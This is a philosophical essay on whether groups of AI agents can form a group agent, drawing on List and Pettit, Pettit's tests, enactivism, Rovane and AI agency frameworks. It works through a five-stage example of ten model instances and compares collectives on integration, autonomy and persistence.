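# Degrees of Group Agency and Borderline AI Collectives

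## What are a group agent, an AI collective and a borderline case?

Group agency is the capacity of a group to act as an agent, with aims that belong to the group and not only to its members. People often talk as if groups had this capacity, saying that a bank wants to expand, a government thinks a treaty will hold, or a church decides to sell a building. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true. Those who accept some of them still have to say which groups qualify as agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the candidates as ranging from ant colonies to corporate boards.

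Developers now run AI systems in groups, which raises the question of whether such a group can itself be an agent. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that pursues a task over many steps. If ten of them work side by side, there may clearly be ten agents and nothing more. If the ten share a plan, a memory and a way to resolve disagreements, the group may start to look like an eleventh agent. Which description is right partly determines who is responsible for what the ten do and whether it is enough to check each of them separately. In borderline cases, neither description clearly fits.

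### What makes something an agent

Much of the argument starts from a definition that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes it word for word. An agent, in paraphrase, is a system with three features:

- representation: it has states that depict how things are in its environment;
- motivation: it has states that specify how things there are to be;
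- the capacity to act on them: it can process both sorts of state, and it intervenes suitably when the environment does not match the specification.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) treats these three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency, whether the candidate is an organism, a machine or a committee.

List and Pettit's example of an agent is a small robot that sets bottles and glasses upright on a table. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains that the robot has receptors that register which objects lie on their side, and wheels, grips and levers with which it adjusts to the size, shape and distance of each one. Poor light may mislead it about a bottle's position, or it may knock a glass off the edge, but it is still an agent so long as it is reliable in normal circumstances. According to Pettit, a sunflower that turns to follow the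 sun is not an agent, although it too reliably brings about a result, because it copes only with variation in the angle of the sun. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal across situations that differ significantly, and Pettit calls this purposive flexibility.

The conditions concern only what the states do, so they do not require consciousness. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, therefore treats beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a target, or as rankings of possible targets, and thinks many AI systems have both. Dai shows how a language model might meet the conditions. Its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) would be the representations, the user's prompt and the fine-tuning would supply the motivation, and producing text would be the action. Dai also argues that this notion of agency is a poor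 guide to ethics. A different objection is that a model's answers change with the wording of the question, so nothing stable inside it deserves to be called a belief. List replies, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate internal representations help with prediction, so training may well produce them, and whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett at times defined an agent as a system whose behaviour becomes "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as a believer with goals. List instead treats the success of explanations in terms of beliefs and goals as evidence of an agency that exists independently of them, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what the ability consists in. The difference matters for doubtful groups. If talk of a group's goals explains its behaviour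 only moderately well, then on Dennett's definition the group is an agent only to a moderate degree. On List's account, the evidence may simply be weak, and there could still be a clear-cut fact about whether the group is an agent.

### A company and a crowd on a beach

People can move in coordination without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from John Searle, in which people in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each person is running for cover individually, though they avoid colliding. If a dance troupe made exactly the same movements as a performance, the dancers would be acting together.

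Acting together is not enough to make people a group agent. Pettit imagines people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone, so they form a chain and bring the child in. They act jointly and with a clear purpose, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what these particular helpful people would probably have come up with.

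The same sort of question has an answer when it is about a company. A company has aims that outlast any one situation and procedures for working out how to pursue them when the situation changes, which Pettit describes as a plan for making plans. If a supplier fails, there is a fact about how the firm would adjust, and that fact stays the same when the staff change. Pettit adds that the fact is indeterminate in certain ways and holds only within the range of situations the firm is organised to handle. He also requires, among other things, that members of a human group knowingly go along with their roles and that the group has an authorised voice and can make commitments. He requires less of an ant colony, which pursues discernible goals through the more or less automatic behaviour of its members. Pettit's distinction does not obviously settle whether AI agents are more like employees or more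 like ants in this respect.

The company is therefore a group agent, meaning a group that itself meets the conditions for agency, over and above its members. The rescuers on the beach are an aggregate, a set of interacting agents that does not itself meet those conditions. Some philosophers would call the company an aggregate too. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes H. D. Lewis's argument, made shortly after the Second World War, that only a single person can do something or bear responsibility for it, so a sentence about what a group did just abbreviates a longer account of what its members did. Lewis argued from respect for the dignity of the individual. This moral reason does not show that a company lacks representations, aims or the means to act on them, so someone who starts from List and Pettit's conditions can grant the moral point and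 still count companies as agents.

### The forms that AI collectives take

An AI collective is several AI agents that affect one another's behaviour, whether or not they form a group agent. In 2026 the term covers at least three arrangements.

One, the Research feature that Anthropic built for its Claude models, has a coordinator, a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the lead agent analyses the user's prompt, devises a strategy and then launches the subagents to search. At the time it described the design, Anthropic considered it a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. The user's aim reaches the subagents through the lead agent, so it is natural to regard the whole as one agent with helpers.

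Other collectives consist of peers that share a message board. For an experiment in automated safety research, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and a server that scored their ideas. Each copy got a slightly different and intentionally ambiguous prompt so that they would not all pursue the same idea. Anthropic's security researchers ran a larger set-up of 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, and gave them all the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. These agents coordinated on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was both new and valid. This collective therefore had a fixed way to settle disputes, which a crowd lacks, but it could not choose its own purpose.

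The loosest form is an open network, where agents from several firms deal with one another. A customer's travel agent might bargain with an airline's booking agent, which in turn consults a bank's payment agent. No one needs to have designed the network as a whole or given it a purpose, and agents can join or leave. Collectives may also become very large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats large-scale collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, roughly meaning a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

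### Ten instances in five stages

Real collectives differ in many respects at once, so it is easier to reason about a made-up case in which we change the situation step by step. The case starts with ten instances of one language model, meaning ten running copies, each with its own conversation and working memory.

1. The ten work for different users and have no contact.
2. They share a message board, where each can read what the others post.
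3. They divide one task, say the repair of a large program, by agreement on the board.
4. A stored plan and a stored memory bind them, and later instances that replace them inherit both.
5. They revise the plan themselves, settle disagreements by a fixed procedure such as a majority vote, and pursue the result for months.

At stage 1 the ten instances are not yet a collective. They will behave much alike, since they are copies of one model, but no instance's behaviour depends on what another does. The board makes them a collective, though still an aggregate. Anthropic's nine researchers were close to this stage, although they shared a research problem. The division of labour at stage 3 resembles the chain on the beach. The agreement covers only one task, and nothing else in the arrangement determines what the ten would do next if the program turned out to be beyond repair.

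Stage 4 is harder to classify. The memory represents how things are, the plan specifies how they should be, and both outlast every member, much as a company's aims outlast its staff. Yet the instances cannot alter the plan, so the group cannot adjust to events that the plan's author did not foresee. It may still be flexible enough to be an agent, since the tabletop robot cannot choose its goal either and counts as one. At stage 5 the group can also reconsider its aims, and on List and Pettit's conditions it has a strong claim to be an agent. Someone who agrees with Lewis will deny that even a stage 5 group is an agent.

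The steps between dividing a task and inheriting a plan can be made smaller. The plan could bind the instances for one hour, then for two, and so on up to a year, which takes 8,760 steps. It is hard to believe that any single extra hour turns a division of labour into a new agent. Filling the other gaps in the same way produces a sorites series, a run of cases from clearly not F to clearly F in which neighbours differ only slightly. "Sorites" comes from the Greek for heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the heap puzzle, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, as three judgments that cannot all be true: ten thousand grains make a heap, one grain more or less never changes whether something is a heap, and one grain is not a heap.

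### Graded, vague, multidimensional, unknown

A borderline case is one to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a man 1.8 metres tall as a borderline case of "tall", and reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has such cases. Three other things also make a yes or no difficult, and they are easy to confuse with being a borderline case.

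Height comes in degrees, but that alone doesn't create unclear cases, since "taller than 173 cm" has an exact boundary. Group agency might be similar, with how groups work varying by degree and a definite point at which a group becomes an agent.

The word "bald" is vague. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as an example of someone clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as an example of someone clearly not bald, and points out that neither the concept nor the way people use the word sets an exact number of hairs as the cutoff for people in between. Vagueness usually involves a scale like this, but it does not have to. It is unclear whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him, and more measurement would not settle the question.

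Being good at tennis has several dimensions. One player may serve better while another has better judgment, and neither may be better overall, because the word "good" doesn't settle which qualities count or how to combine them. An exact rule is possible here too. Body mass index, for example, combines two dimensions by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres. The usual test counts an adult as obese above 30, which corresponds to 97.2 kilograms for someone 1.8 metres tall. Collectives also vary along several dimensions, such as how closely the members depend on one another and how long the group lasts. A team of agents that coordinates every minute and disbands at the end of the day therefore need not rank above or below a loose one that keeps its plan for a year.

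Some things are merely unknown. A new colleague has a definite number of siblings, and a stranger can find it out by asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which only some particular means of inquiry fail to settle, from absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. Some murder cases in which the suspect had an identical twin were relative borderline cases, because detectives could not decide them until they learned that twins have different fingerprints.

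An engineer who cannot tell whether the ten instances read one another's posts lacks evidence, as the detectives do, and the server logs will help. If the engineer had every log, prompt and post and still could not say whether the ten at stage 4 are a group agent, we would naturally suspect that the case is vague. Philosophers who believe that even "bald" has a hidden exact boundary would say that this, too, is ignorance. The range of borderline cases also has no clear limits, just as twilight is borderline between day and night and nobody can say exactly when it starts.

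A case may seem vague only because we haven't yet found the test that settles it. For example, we can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. There may be a similar test for Stage 4, perhaps whether the group can notice that its plan is failing, and in that case the engineer stopped looking too soon.

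## Is group agency all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Suppose the engineer finds a test that settles whether the ten instances are an agent at stage 4, where they inherit a stored plan that they cannot change. This would satisfy anyone who holds the threshold view, on which a group either is an agent or is not. On the degree view, groups can be more or less of an agent, and the ten have more agency at stage 4 than at stage 3. The range view combines the two, holding that every group past a certain line is fully an agent, though some can do much more than others.

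### Pettit's test

Pettit's chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* describes two sorts of evidence that something is an agent. We can watch how it copes with its impersonal environment, as the tabletop robot copes with bottles. We can also deal with it as we deal with people, for instance by making an agreement and seeing whether it keeps its side. Pettit thinks that, in practice, only interpersonal evidence can establish that a group is an agent.

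A likely reason is that a group's effects on its surroundings can usually be explained in terms of its individual members. Each rescuer's wish to save the child, for example, fully explains what the group on the beach achieves. It's harder to explain in this way why a bank honours a thirty-year loan that nobody now working there agreed to. Pettit concludes that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments, and that they are not mere fronts for individuals.

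Suppose a user asks the ten instances to leave the login code alone until Friday. At stage 2, where they only share a message board, one instance may agree, but it cannot bind the other nine. At stage 3, all ten can agree on the board, and the promise lasts as long as those ten do. At stage 4, the promise can go into the stored memory, so an instance that starts on Thursday inherits it. Pettit's test therefore seems to put the line between stages 3 and 4. However, if only the plan's outside author can add commitments, the user's agreement is really with the author, and the group is a front.

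The test looks for evidence of agency, so a group that fails it might still be an agent. A group may have no way to talk to outsiders, and Pettit himself accepts that an ant colony pursues goals. The case for relying on promises is also weaker with AI systems. Nobody can rerun the beach rescue with a life raft on the sand, but an engineer can restart the ten instances from the same saved state a hundred times, changing one circumstance each time. These runs could show fairly directly whether there is a stable answer to what the group would have done.

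The test also doesn't guarantee a sharp line. A group might keep 95 promises out of 100, or keep its promises about code and forget the ones about deadlines, so someone still has to decide how reliable a group must be to pass.

### Processes that keep one another going

The enactive approach in cognitive science models agency on the way living things maintain themselves, and it sets a different threshold for agency. Enactivists say that an agent must be an individual, and that its own activity must make it one. A plant is a single system because its roots, stem and leaves sustain one another, whereas a desk with its lamp and papers is a single system only because somebody uses it that way.

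Operational closure means that processes sustain one another in a loop, as when process A sustains process B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. Enactivists add that the processes are precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. This excludes crystals, which persist once formed. The sun also sustains a plant, but the plant does not sustain the sun, so the sun is part of the plant's environment.

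The philosopher Raimo Tuomela gives the example of John and Jane, a couple who agree to paint their house together. He counts them as a group agent, roughly because they take themselves to be one. On the enactive account they aren't one, since Jane can carry on painting if John gets injured. They would become one if they set up a company in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting, because the business would need them both. If John then left and Jane took over his work, the group agent would no longer exist.

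This reasoning makes the rescuers on the beach a group agent, because the chain breaks if somebody in the middle lets go. It doesn't matter that they go home afterwards, since agents last for different lengths of time. List and Pettit deny that the chain is an agent. So two versions of the threshold view disagree about this case even though neither is missing any facts. They disagree partly because enactivists don't require representations, and count plants and bacteria as agents. Someone who does require representations can still use operational closure to decide when a group is one system.

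At stage 2 the ten fail this test, because they would carry on working if the board went down. At stage 3 the answer depends on how they divided the work. If each instance repairs its own file, they are like John and Jane with their brushes. If no instance can proceed until the others deliver their parts, they are more like the chain. At stage 4 the instances keep the memory up to date and new instances follow it, which looks like closure. But the memory is more like a crystal than a leaf, in that a stored file doesn't run down when ignored.

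Dependence also varies in strength. If one person on the beach refuses to help, the chain is shorter and the rescue harder, but there may still be a chain. Enactivists want a yes-or-no answer about whether a group is an agent, but they base it on a relation that comes in degrees.

### The case for degrees

The same is true of the other conditions. A group can have a more or less accurate picture of its surroundings, and its plan can guide more or less of what its members do. At stage 2 the board gives the ten something like a common picture but no common goal. Stage 3 adds a goal for one task, and stage 4 makes both the picture and the goal last. The degree view easily accounts for the series of plans that each bind the ten for an hour longer than the last, because each extra hour adds a little agency and no single hour has to turn the group into an agent.

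Deborah Tollefsen's account offers one route to this view. She holds that we are justified in treating organisations as agents because we can successfully explain their actions by beliefs, intentions and desires. Many other defenders of group agency are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causes and effects. *Groups as Agents*, a review of Tollefsen's book of the same name, reports her argument that functionalism fails to capture what we do when we ascribe mental states. If successful explanation makes a group an agent, then agency should come in degrees, as it does on Dennett's definition.

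The philosopher Lars Moen argues that ascribing agency to groups doesn't help us predict or explain their behaviour, because members act strategically. Suppose a committee member wants to end a project and therefore votes that the budget is too small, regardless of the figures. Knowing the committee's official "belief" about the budget then does little to help us predict how it will respond to new figures, and we would do better to know what the members want. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions have less reason to act strategically against one another, so this problem may be milder for them than for a human committee. The problem would return if their prompts gave them conflicting aims.

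In *Macrocognition*, Huebner (2013) says that some collective minds are more like those of honeybees or cats than those of humans. This can sound like a claim about degrees of agency, but it is about kinds of mind, since a cat is fully an agent even though it can do less than a person. Huebner also sets a minimum of flexible, goal-directed behaviour that comes from integrated representational systems.

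Another of Huebner's requirements is stricter than anything in List and Pettit. A review of his book in Metapsychology illustrates it with a panel of judges who vote on the premises of a case. The requirement rules out collective mentality here, because each judge could draw the conclusion alone, using the same kind of capacity we would be ascribing to the panel. By this standard even stage 5 is doubtful, since any one of the ten instances could assess the plan without the others. A group of narrow specialists, none able to handle the whole problem, would be a better candidate.

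The philosopher Frederick Stoutland (2008) accepts that social groups are genuine agents. He thinks there is no sharp line between plural agents, such as a few people doing something together, and collective agents, though he considers the differences significant. A blurred boundary between these two types of agent doesn't imply that anything is only partly an agent.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle that might also seem to favour degrees. Pettit says that a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a collective, but it is hard to see how a collective could undertake anything unless it was already an agent. On the degree view, a group could become an agent gradually, with each small step relying on the agency it already has. But the threshold view can also answer the puzzle. The rescuers form a chain by acting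 jointly, without first being a group agent. Similarly, the ten instances at stage 3 could each help write a lasting plan, and the group agent would exist only once the plan was in force.

### Does more of the capacity make more of an agent?

The capacities that make up agency come in degrees, but it doesn't follow that agency does too. A boat can have more or less spare buoyancy, but one whose sides rise two centimetres above the water is just as much afloat as one whose sides rise a metre. The second boat is only safer and able to carry more. Warmth does come in degrees, because to have more heat is to be warmer. To get from graded capacities to graded agency, we need the further premise that agency is like warmth and not like floating.

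On List and Pettit's definition, group agency is closer to all-or-nothing. They ask whether a system has states that represent and motivate, and whether it acts on them. A goal that guides a group through a hundred kinds of situation applies more widely than one that guides it through ten, but it isn't more of a goal. Some cases near the threshold will be doubtful, such as a plan that the AI instances consult one time in twenty, but that doesn't make group agency above the threshold a matter of degree.

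If instead agency consists in how well talk of beliefs and goals predicts behaviour, as Dennett at times suggested, then agency comes in degrees. But predictive value depends on who is predicting. An engineer with every log may have little use for talk of the group's goals, while a customer who sees only the finished code finds it indispensable, even though the group is the same in both cases. Dennett's defenders can reply that the pattern in the group's behaviour is real whether or not the engineer needs it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes agency depend on the pattern, which raises the question of how much of a pattern a group needs to count as an agent.

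The fact that capacities come in degrees does not entail that agency does. If agency is defined in terms of states and actions, there is good reason to distinguish the two, and the range view does so explicitly.

### Points inside a circle

John Rawls introduced the idea of a range property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to explain how people with unequal abilities can be equals. For example, a point (x, y) is inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin if x² + y² is less than 1. The point (0, 0) is at the centre and (0.9, 0.3) is close to the edge, since 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but neither is more inside than the other. Rawls thought being a moral person was like this. People have the relevant capacities to different extents, but everyone above the minimum has an equal claim to justice.

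On the range view, stage 2 is outside the circle, since the ten share information but have no common goal. Stage 3 is outside or very near the edge. Stage 4 is probably just inside and stage 5 further in. A stage 4 group with a plan for a month and one with a plan for a year would equally be group agents, even though the second is far more capable of long projects.

Critics of Rawls's range property ask why a small difference in capacities at the threshold should matter so much when much larger differences above it do not matter at all. If the capacities are what count, perhaps status should be proportional to them. Rawls's defenders reply that the range property suits his purpose, which was only to set fair terms of cooperation. Anyone who can cooperate is owed fair terms, and being exceptionally good at cooperating doesn't earn fairer ones.

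The same defence can be made for group agency, but only for some purposes. If we want to know whether a promise has bound a group or only its members, it matters whether the group can make promises, and a group that barely can is as bound as one that does so easily. If we want to know how closely to supervise the ten instances, their position inside the circle matters a great deal, and a very capable aggregate may need more supervision than a weak group agent. Rawls's circle also has an exact edge, whereas a realistic version of the range view would have a blurred one, and stage 4 might fall within the blur.

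### Rovane on rational unity

Carol Rovane holds that there is an individual agent wherever there is a commitment to meeting the requirements of individual rationality, which are to resolve contradictions among one's beliefs, accept what they imply, and rank one's preferences consistently. This rational unity must be achieved. Human beings usually achieve it within a single life, but several can achieve it together and become one agent, and one human being can contain more than one agent. Bayne's (2000) review of Rovane's book *The Bounds of Agency* contrasts this with John Locke's view that the unity of consciousness makes a person. For Rovane, a person is a rational point of view, which need not coincide with a stream of consciousness.

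Rovane's account seems to allow for partial unity. In *Why do individuals matter?* she says that people engaged in joint endeavours achieve "in degree" the kind of unity characteristic of an individual person. She sets aside "rational automata" as a contested case, so applying her account to AI collectives goes beyond what she claims in that essay.

Partial unity is different from narrow unity. If the ten instances commit only to a consistent view about the program, they could form a complete agent with a narrow range of concerns. A group's unity is partial when it has such a commitment but falls short of it.

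Majority voting shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the ten instances must rank three plans, A, B and C. Four prefer A to B and B to C, three prefer B to C and C to A, and three prefer C to A and A to B. Each instance's ranking is consistent, but A beats B by seven votes to three, B beats C by seven to three, and C beats A by six to four, so the group's preferences are circular. On Rovane's account, this alone doesn't stop the group from being an agent, since people have inconsistent preferences too. Whether it is an agent depends on whether it is committed to resolving them. Her account is therefore close to the range view, since this commitment determines whether a group is an agent, while agents vary in how much unity they achieve.

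Bayne objects that Rovane's account is circular. According to Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to consider it when I deliberate, and I ought to resolve conflicts among my own thoughts but need not resolve all my disagreements with you. Bayne asks which thoughts I ought to consider, and the only available answer seems to be the ones that are mine. This problem matters in practice at stage 3, when one instance posts that a bug is fixed and another posts that it isn't. If the ten instances are one agent, this is a contradiction that the agent ought to resolve. If they are an aggregate, two agents disagree and need not resolve it.

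Rovane could escape the circle if we can identify the commitment without first deciding whose thoughts are whose. This may be possible at stage 4. If the stored plan requires instances to settle conflicting entries in the memory before doing further work, and they do so, we can point to that practice as evidence of the commitment. At stage 3 no such rule extends beyond the current task, so Rovane's account doesn't clearly classify the ten instances.

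### Separate thresholds

List distinguishes intentional agency, moral agency and consciousness, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "a real agent". Intentional agency is the capacity to represent, have goals and act. Moral agency also requires the capacity to judge what is right or wrong and act on those judgments. An entity is conscious if there is something it is like to be that entity. A dog presumably has intentional agency and consciousness but not moral agency. List thinks a well-organised company can have intentional and moral agency, but doubts that it is conscious. The three therefore don't form a single scale, and passing the threshold for one doesn't bring a group closer to all the others.

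Intentional agency, moral agency and consciousness need not behave alike. Intentional agency might be a range property while consciousness comes in degrees, or the other way round. At stage 4, the group of ten may have intentional agency, because its plan and memory guide it through many situations. Each member may be able to recognise that part of the plan is wrong, but the group lacks moral agency if nothing in the arrangement lets that judgment change what the group does. A rule that stops work whenever seven of the ten object would give the group at least a rudimentary form of moral agency, but it would not obviously help settle whether the group is conscious.

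## Along which dimensions does group agency vary?

On the range view, two groups can both be fully agents even if one lies much further inside the circle than the other. To say how much further, we need to know the dimensions along which agency varies. Researchers who study AI have proposed between three and seven, nearly always with single systems in mind, so we have to check what each dimension means for a group.

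### Profiles of single systems

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far it affects the world without a human stepping in. Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if it had a measurable objective, and long-term planning is how far its decisions build on one another over time. Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and take the notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms and to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They did not intend to define agency for "arbitrary entities", so applying their list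 to groups goes beyond their claims. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* has a similar list, but it replaces underspecification with autonomy and adds acting for reasons.

Also in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a single quantity, "agenticness", in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Its four components are the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of the environments it can handle, its adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and how reliably it works without supervision. For example, a program that plays any board game expertly handles more complex environments than one that plays only chess. They saw no clear line between agents and models such as GPT-4. They wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on basic safety practices, so that at least one person or company is accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

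In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel score AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and call the four scores an "agentic profile". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. They don't add up the scores, because they want regulators to match safeguards to each property separately.

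In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, forming expectations, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each agent is a point in a seven-dimensional space, and clusters of points might correspond to types of agent. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan, so it scores low overall. Chai and Railton wanted to explain how agency contributes to intelligence and why it makes AI riskier. They mention in a footnote that an organised group made up of agents may itself be capable of agency.

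The dimensions in Willem Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* are categories, unlike those of a profile. Agency is either moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. A company's legal agency is collective and non-human, a combination Fourie considers conventional. He wanted to allow for the possibility that an AI system could have legal agency without being a moral agent. The typology doesn't help much with the ten instances at stage 4, because we would have to know whether they form a collective agent before we could classify them.

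### Goals and effects

Goal complexity applies to groups with little change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from pursuing one goal fairly directly, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. A group can do all of this. Dividing up the work is one way to break a goal into subgoals, as the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature does whenever it launches subagents to search.

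A group's goal complexity is easy to overestimate, though. One suggested proxy is the length of the plan a task requires, compared with what a human would need. Ten unconnected instances that each finish a one-day job have done ten days of human work, but their ten simple goals don't add up to one complex goal. An intricate result also doesn't show that the group had a goal. The travel, airline and bank agents in an open network may produce an elaborate pattern of bookings that neither any single agent nor any group of them was aiming at.

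Efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment, also applies to groups, and a group can have more of it than most of its members. If nine of the ten instances can only propose changes to a program, while the tenth can install them, the nine can affect the running program by persuading the tenth. An engineer who scored the instances one at a time would find nine that look harmless and might supervise only the tenth. But efficacy doesn't distinguish group agents from aggregates, since a crowd leaving a stadium can flatten a barrier without having any aims as a crowd.

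Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and here too a group can surpass its members. A translator, a tax specialist and a programmer together cover more than any one of them. But the group is more general only if something in it directs each problem to the right member. If the user has to do that, the user has three narrow tools. Learning also depends on organisation. If the ten instances share a memory, one instance's mistake on Monday can change what all ten do on Tuesday. Without shared memory, individual instances may learn without the group learning.

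### Autonomy from whom?

A group could be autonomous from its operators or from its members. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which usually comes from humans but can come from another AI system. In a collective, that system may be a fellow member. For example, a lead agent's instructions are external to a subagent but internal to the group.

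The members' autonomy and the group's autonomy can therefore change in opposite directions. If the ten instances adopt a rule that nobody starts work without a majority vote, each of them has less autonomy than before. The group may have more, since it now settles questions it previously left to chance or to the user.

"Autonomy from the members" could also mean that the group's decisions don't just repeat what one member wants. If one instance dictates everything, nobody outside directs the group, but by Pettit's standard the group looks like a front for that instance. This problem is better described as a defect of integration, since the decisions don't depend on the state of the group as a whole. Autonomy is then how far the group decides what to do without outside direction.

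One sign of autonomy is what is left for the user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels, in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the system's capabilities. With a collective, the user's role towards one member may differ from their role towards the group. A user might approve every message that one instance sends but only observe what the other nine decide on the board. Better signs of the group's autonomy are how many of its joint decisions wait for a person, what it does when instructions stop coming, and who can rewrite its plan.

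These signs can still mislead, because a system may run unattended without deciding anything. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but affect only the product they make and have no agency in the relevant sense. A whole production line can also run unattended, with robots that depend closely on one another, but engineers decided in advance what it would do. Most AI systems decide some things but not others. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly still set the end goals, while the systems choose subgoals and plans. The 45 Claude agents that looked for software vulnerabilities fit this description.

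### Integration

None of these frameworks has a separate dimension for integration, probably because assessing a single system rarely requires one. The developer has already decided where the system begins and ends, and everyone else scores what falls within those boundaries. With a group, it may be unclear whether there is one system to score.

Integration is how much each member's behaviour depends on the other members and on states of the whole group. Members can behave alike without being integrated, as the unconnected copies at stage 1 do. To test for integration, we have to change something and see who reacts. An engineer could pause one instance and check whether the others take over its work, or alter an entry in the shared memory and count how many instances act on the new version. A more demanding test is to show one instance evidence that the plan is failing and see whether this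 changes what the others do.

If experiments are impossible, the logs may show instances waiting for one another's results or dropping their own proposals after losing a vote. The number of messages is a poor guide to how much instances depend on one another, since they can post many messages and ignore the ones they read. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of dependence between the parts of a system.

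The direction of dependence also matters. Pausing the lead agent in Anthropic's Research feature stops the whole project, whereas pausing one subagent stops only one line of search. The subagents depend heavily on the lead agent but hardly at all on one another. Such one-way dependence is weaker evidence of a group agent than mutual dependence, since the lead agent's own goal may explain everything the subagents do.

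### Persistence

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) comes closest to including persistence. It aims to measure and control the agency of individual AI agents along three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Its proposals include limiting agency in particular domains and basing insurance prices on how agentic a system is.

A single agent's persistence is mainly a matter of time, but a group's also depends on turnover. We can define a group's persistence as how long, and through which changes of members, it keeps its goals and memory. Time and turnover can vary independently. If the same ten instances work together for a month, we can't tell whether a goal belongs to the group or only to those ten. If all ten have been replaced by the afternoon and the group is still keeping its promise to leave the login code alone until Friday, we have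 better evidence that the goal belongs to the group, after only a few hours.

Persistence is therefore easiest to see when members leave. Observers can then check whether a new instance picks up unfinished work without a person briefing it, and whether the group honours commitments made by instances that no longer run. It also helps to damage a copy of the plan and see whether the members notice and restore it. The plan's survival alone doesn't show that they maintain it, because a file they ignored would last just as long.

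A group can change its goals and still persist. At stage 5 the ten revise their plan by a fixed procedure, so we can trace how each version led to the next. If an outsider replaces the plan overnight, the group's memory may survive intact, but its goals do not. The boundary between these cases is blurred, for example when the ten adopt an outsider's suggestion after a hurried vote. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly ask when a single system becomes a different agent, since giving a model new tools or a memory can change its profile considerably. In a collective, the question comes up whenever an instance joins or leaves.

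### Three collectives, several rankings

We can score three hypothetical collectives from 0 to 5 on integration, autonomy and persistence. Collective A is a team of instances that coordinate every minute on a job the user has specified in detail, and disband in the evening. Collective B is a loose network that chooses its own projects and continues them for months, although its members seldom react to one another. Collective C is a team with a shared plan for two weeks and some freedom in how to carry it out.

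| Collective | Integration | Autonomy | Persistence | Total with equal weights | Total with integration tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

None of the three beats another on every dimension. With equal weights the order is B, C, A. If integration counts three times as much, the order reverses to A, C, B.

More generally, if integration counts w times as much as each of the other two dimensions, the totals are 4w + 2 for A, w + 7 for B and 3w + 4 for C. B has the highest total when w is below 1.5, C when it is between 1.5 and 2, and A when it is above 2. So any of the three can be the most agentic, and none of these weights is obviously unreasonable.

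Even if we agree on the weights, the ranking can depend on how we assign the scores. A 4 means more integration than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Someone who thinks it is much larger could give A a 10 instead of a 4. The order of the three on integration would stay the same, but with equal weights the totals would be 12 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, which is yet another ranking.

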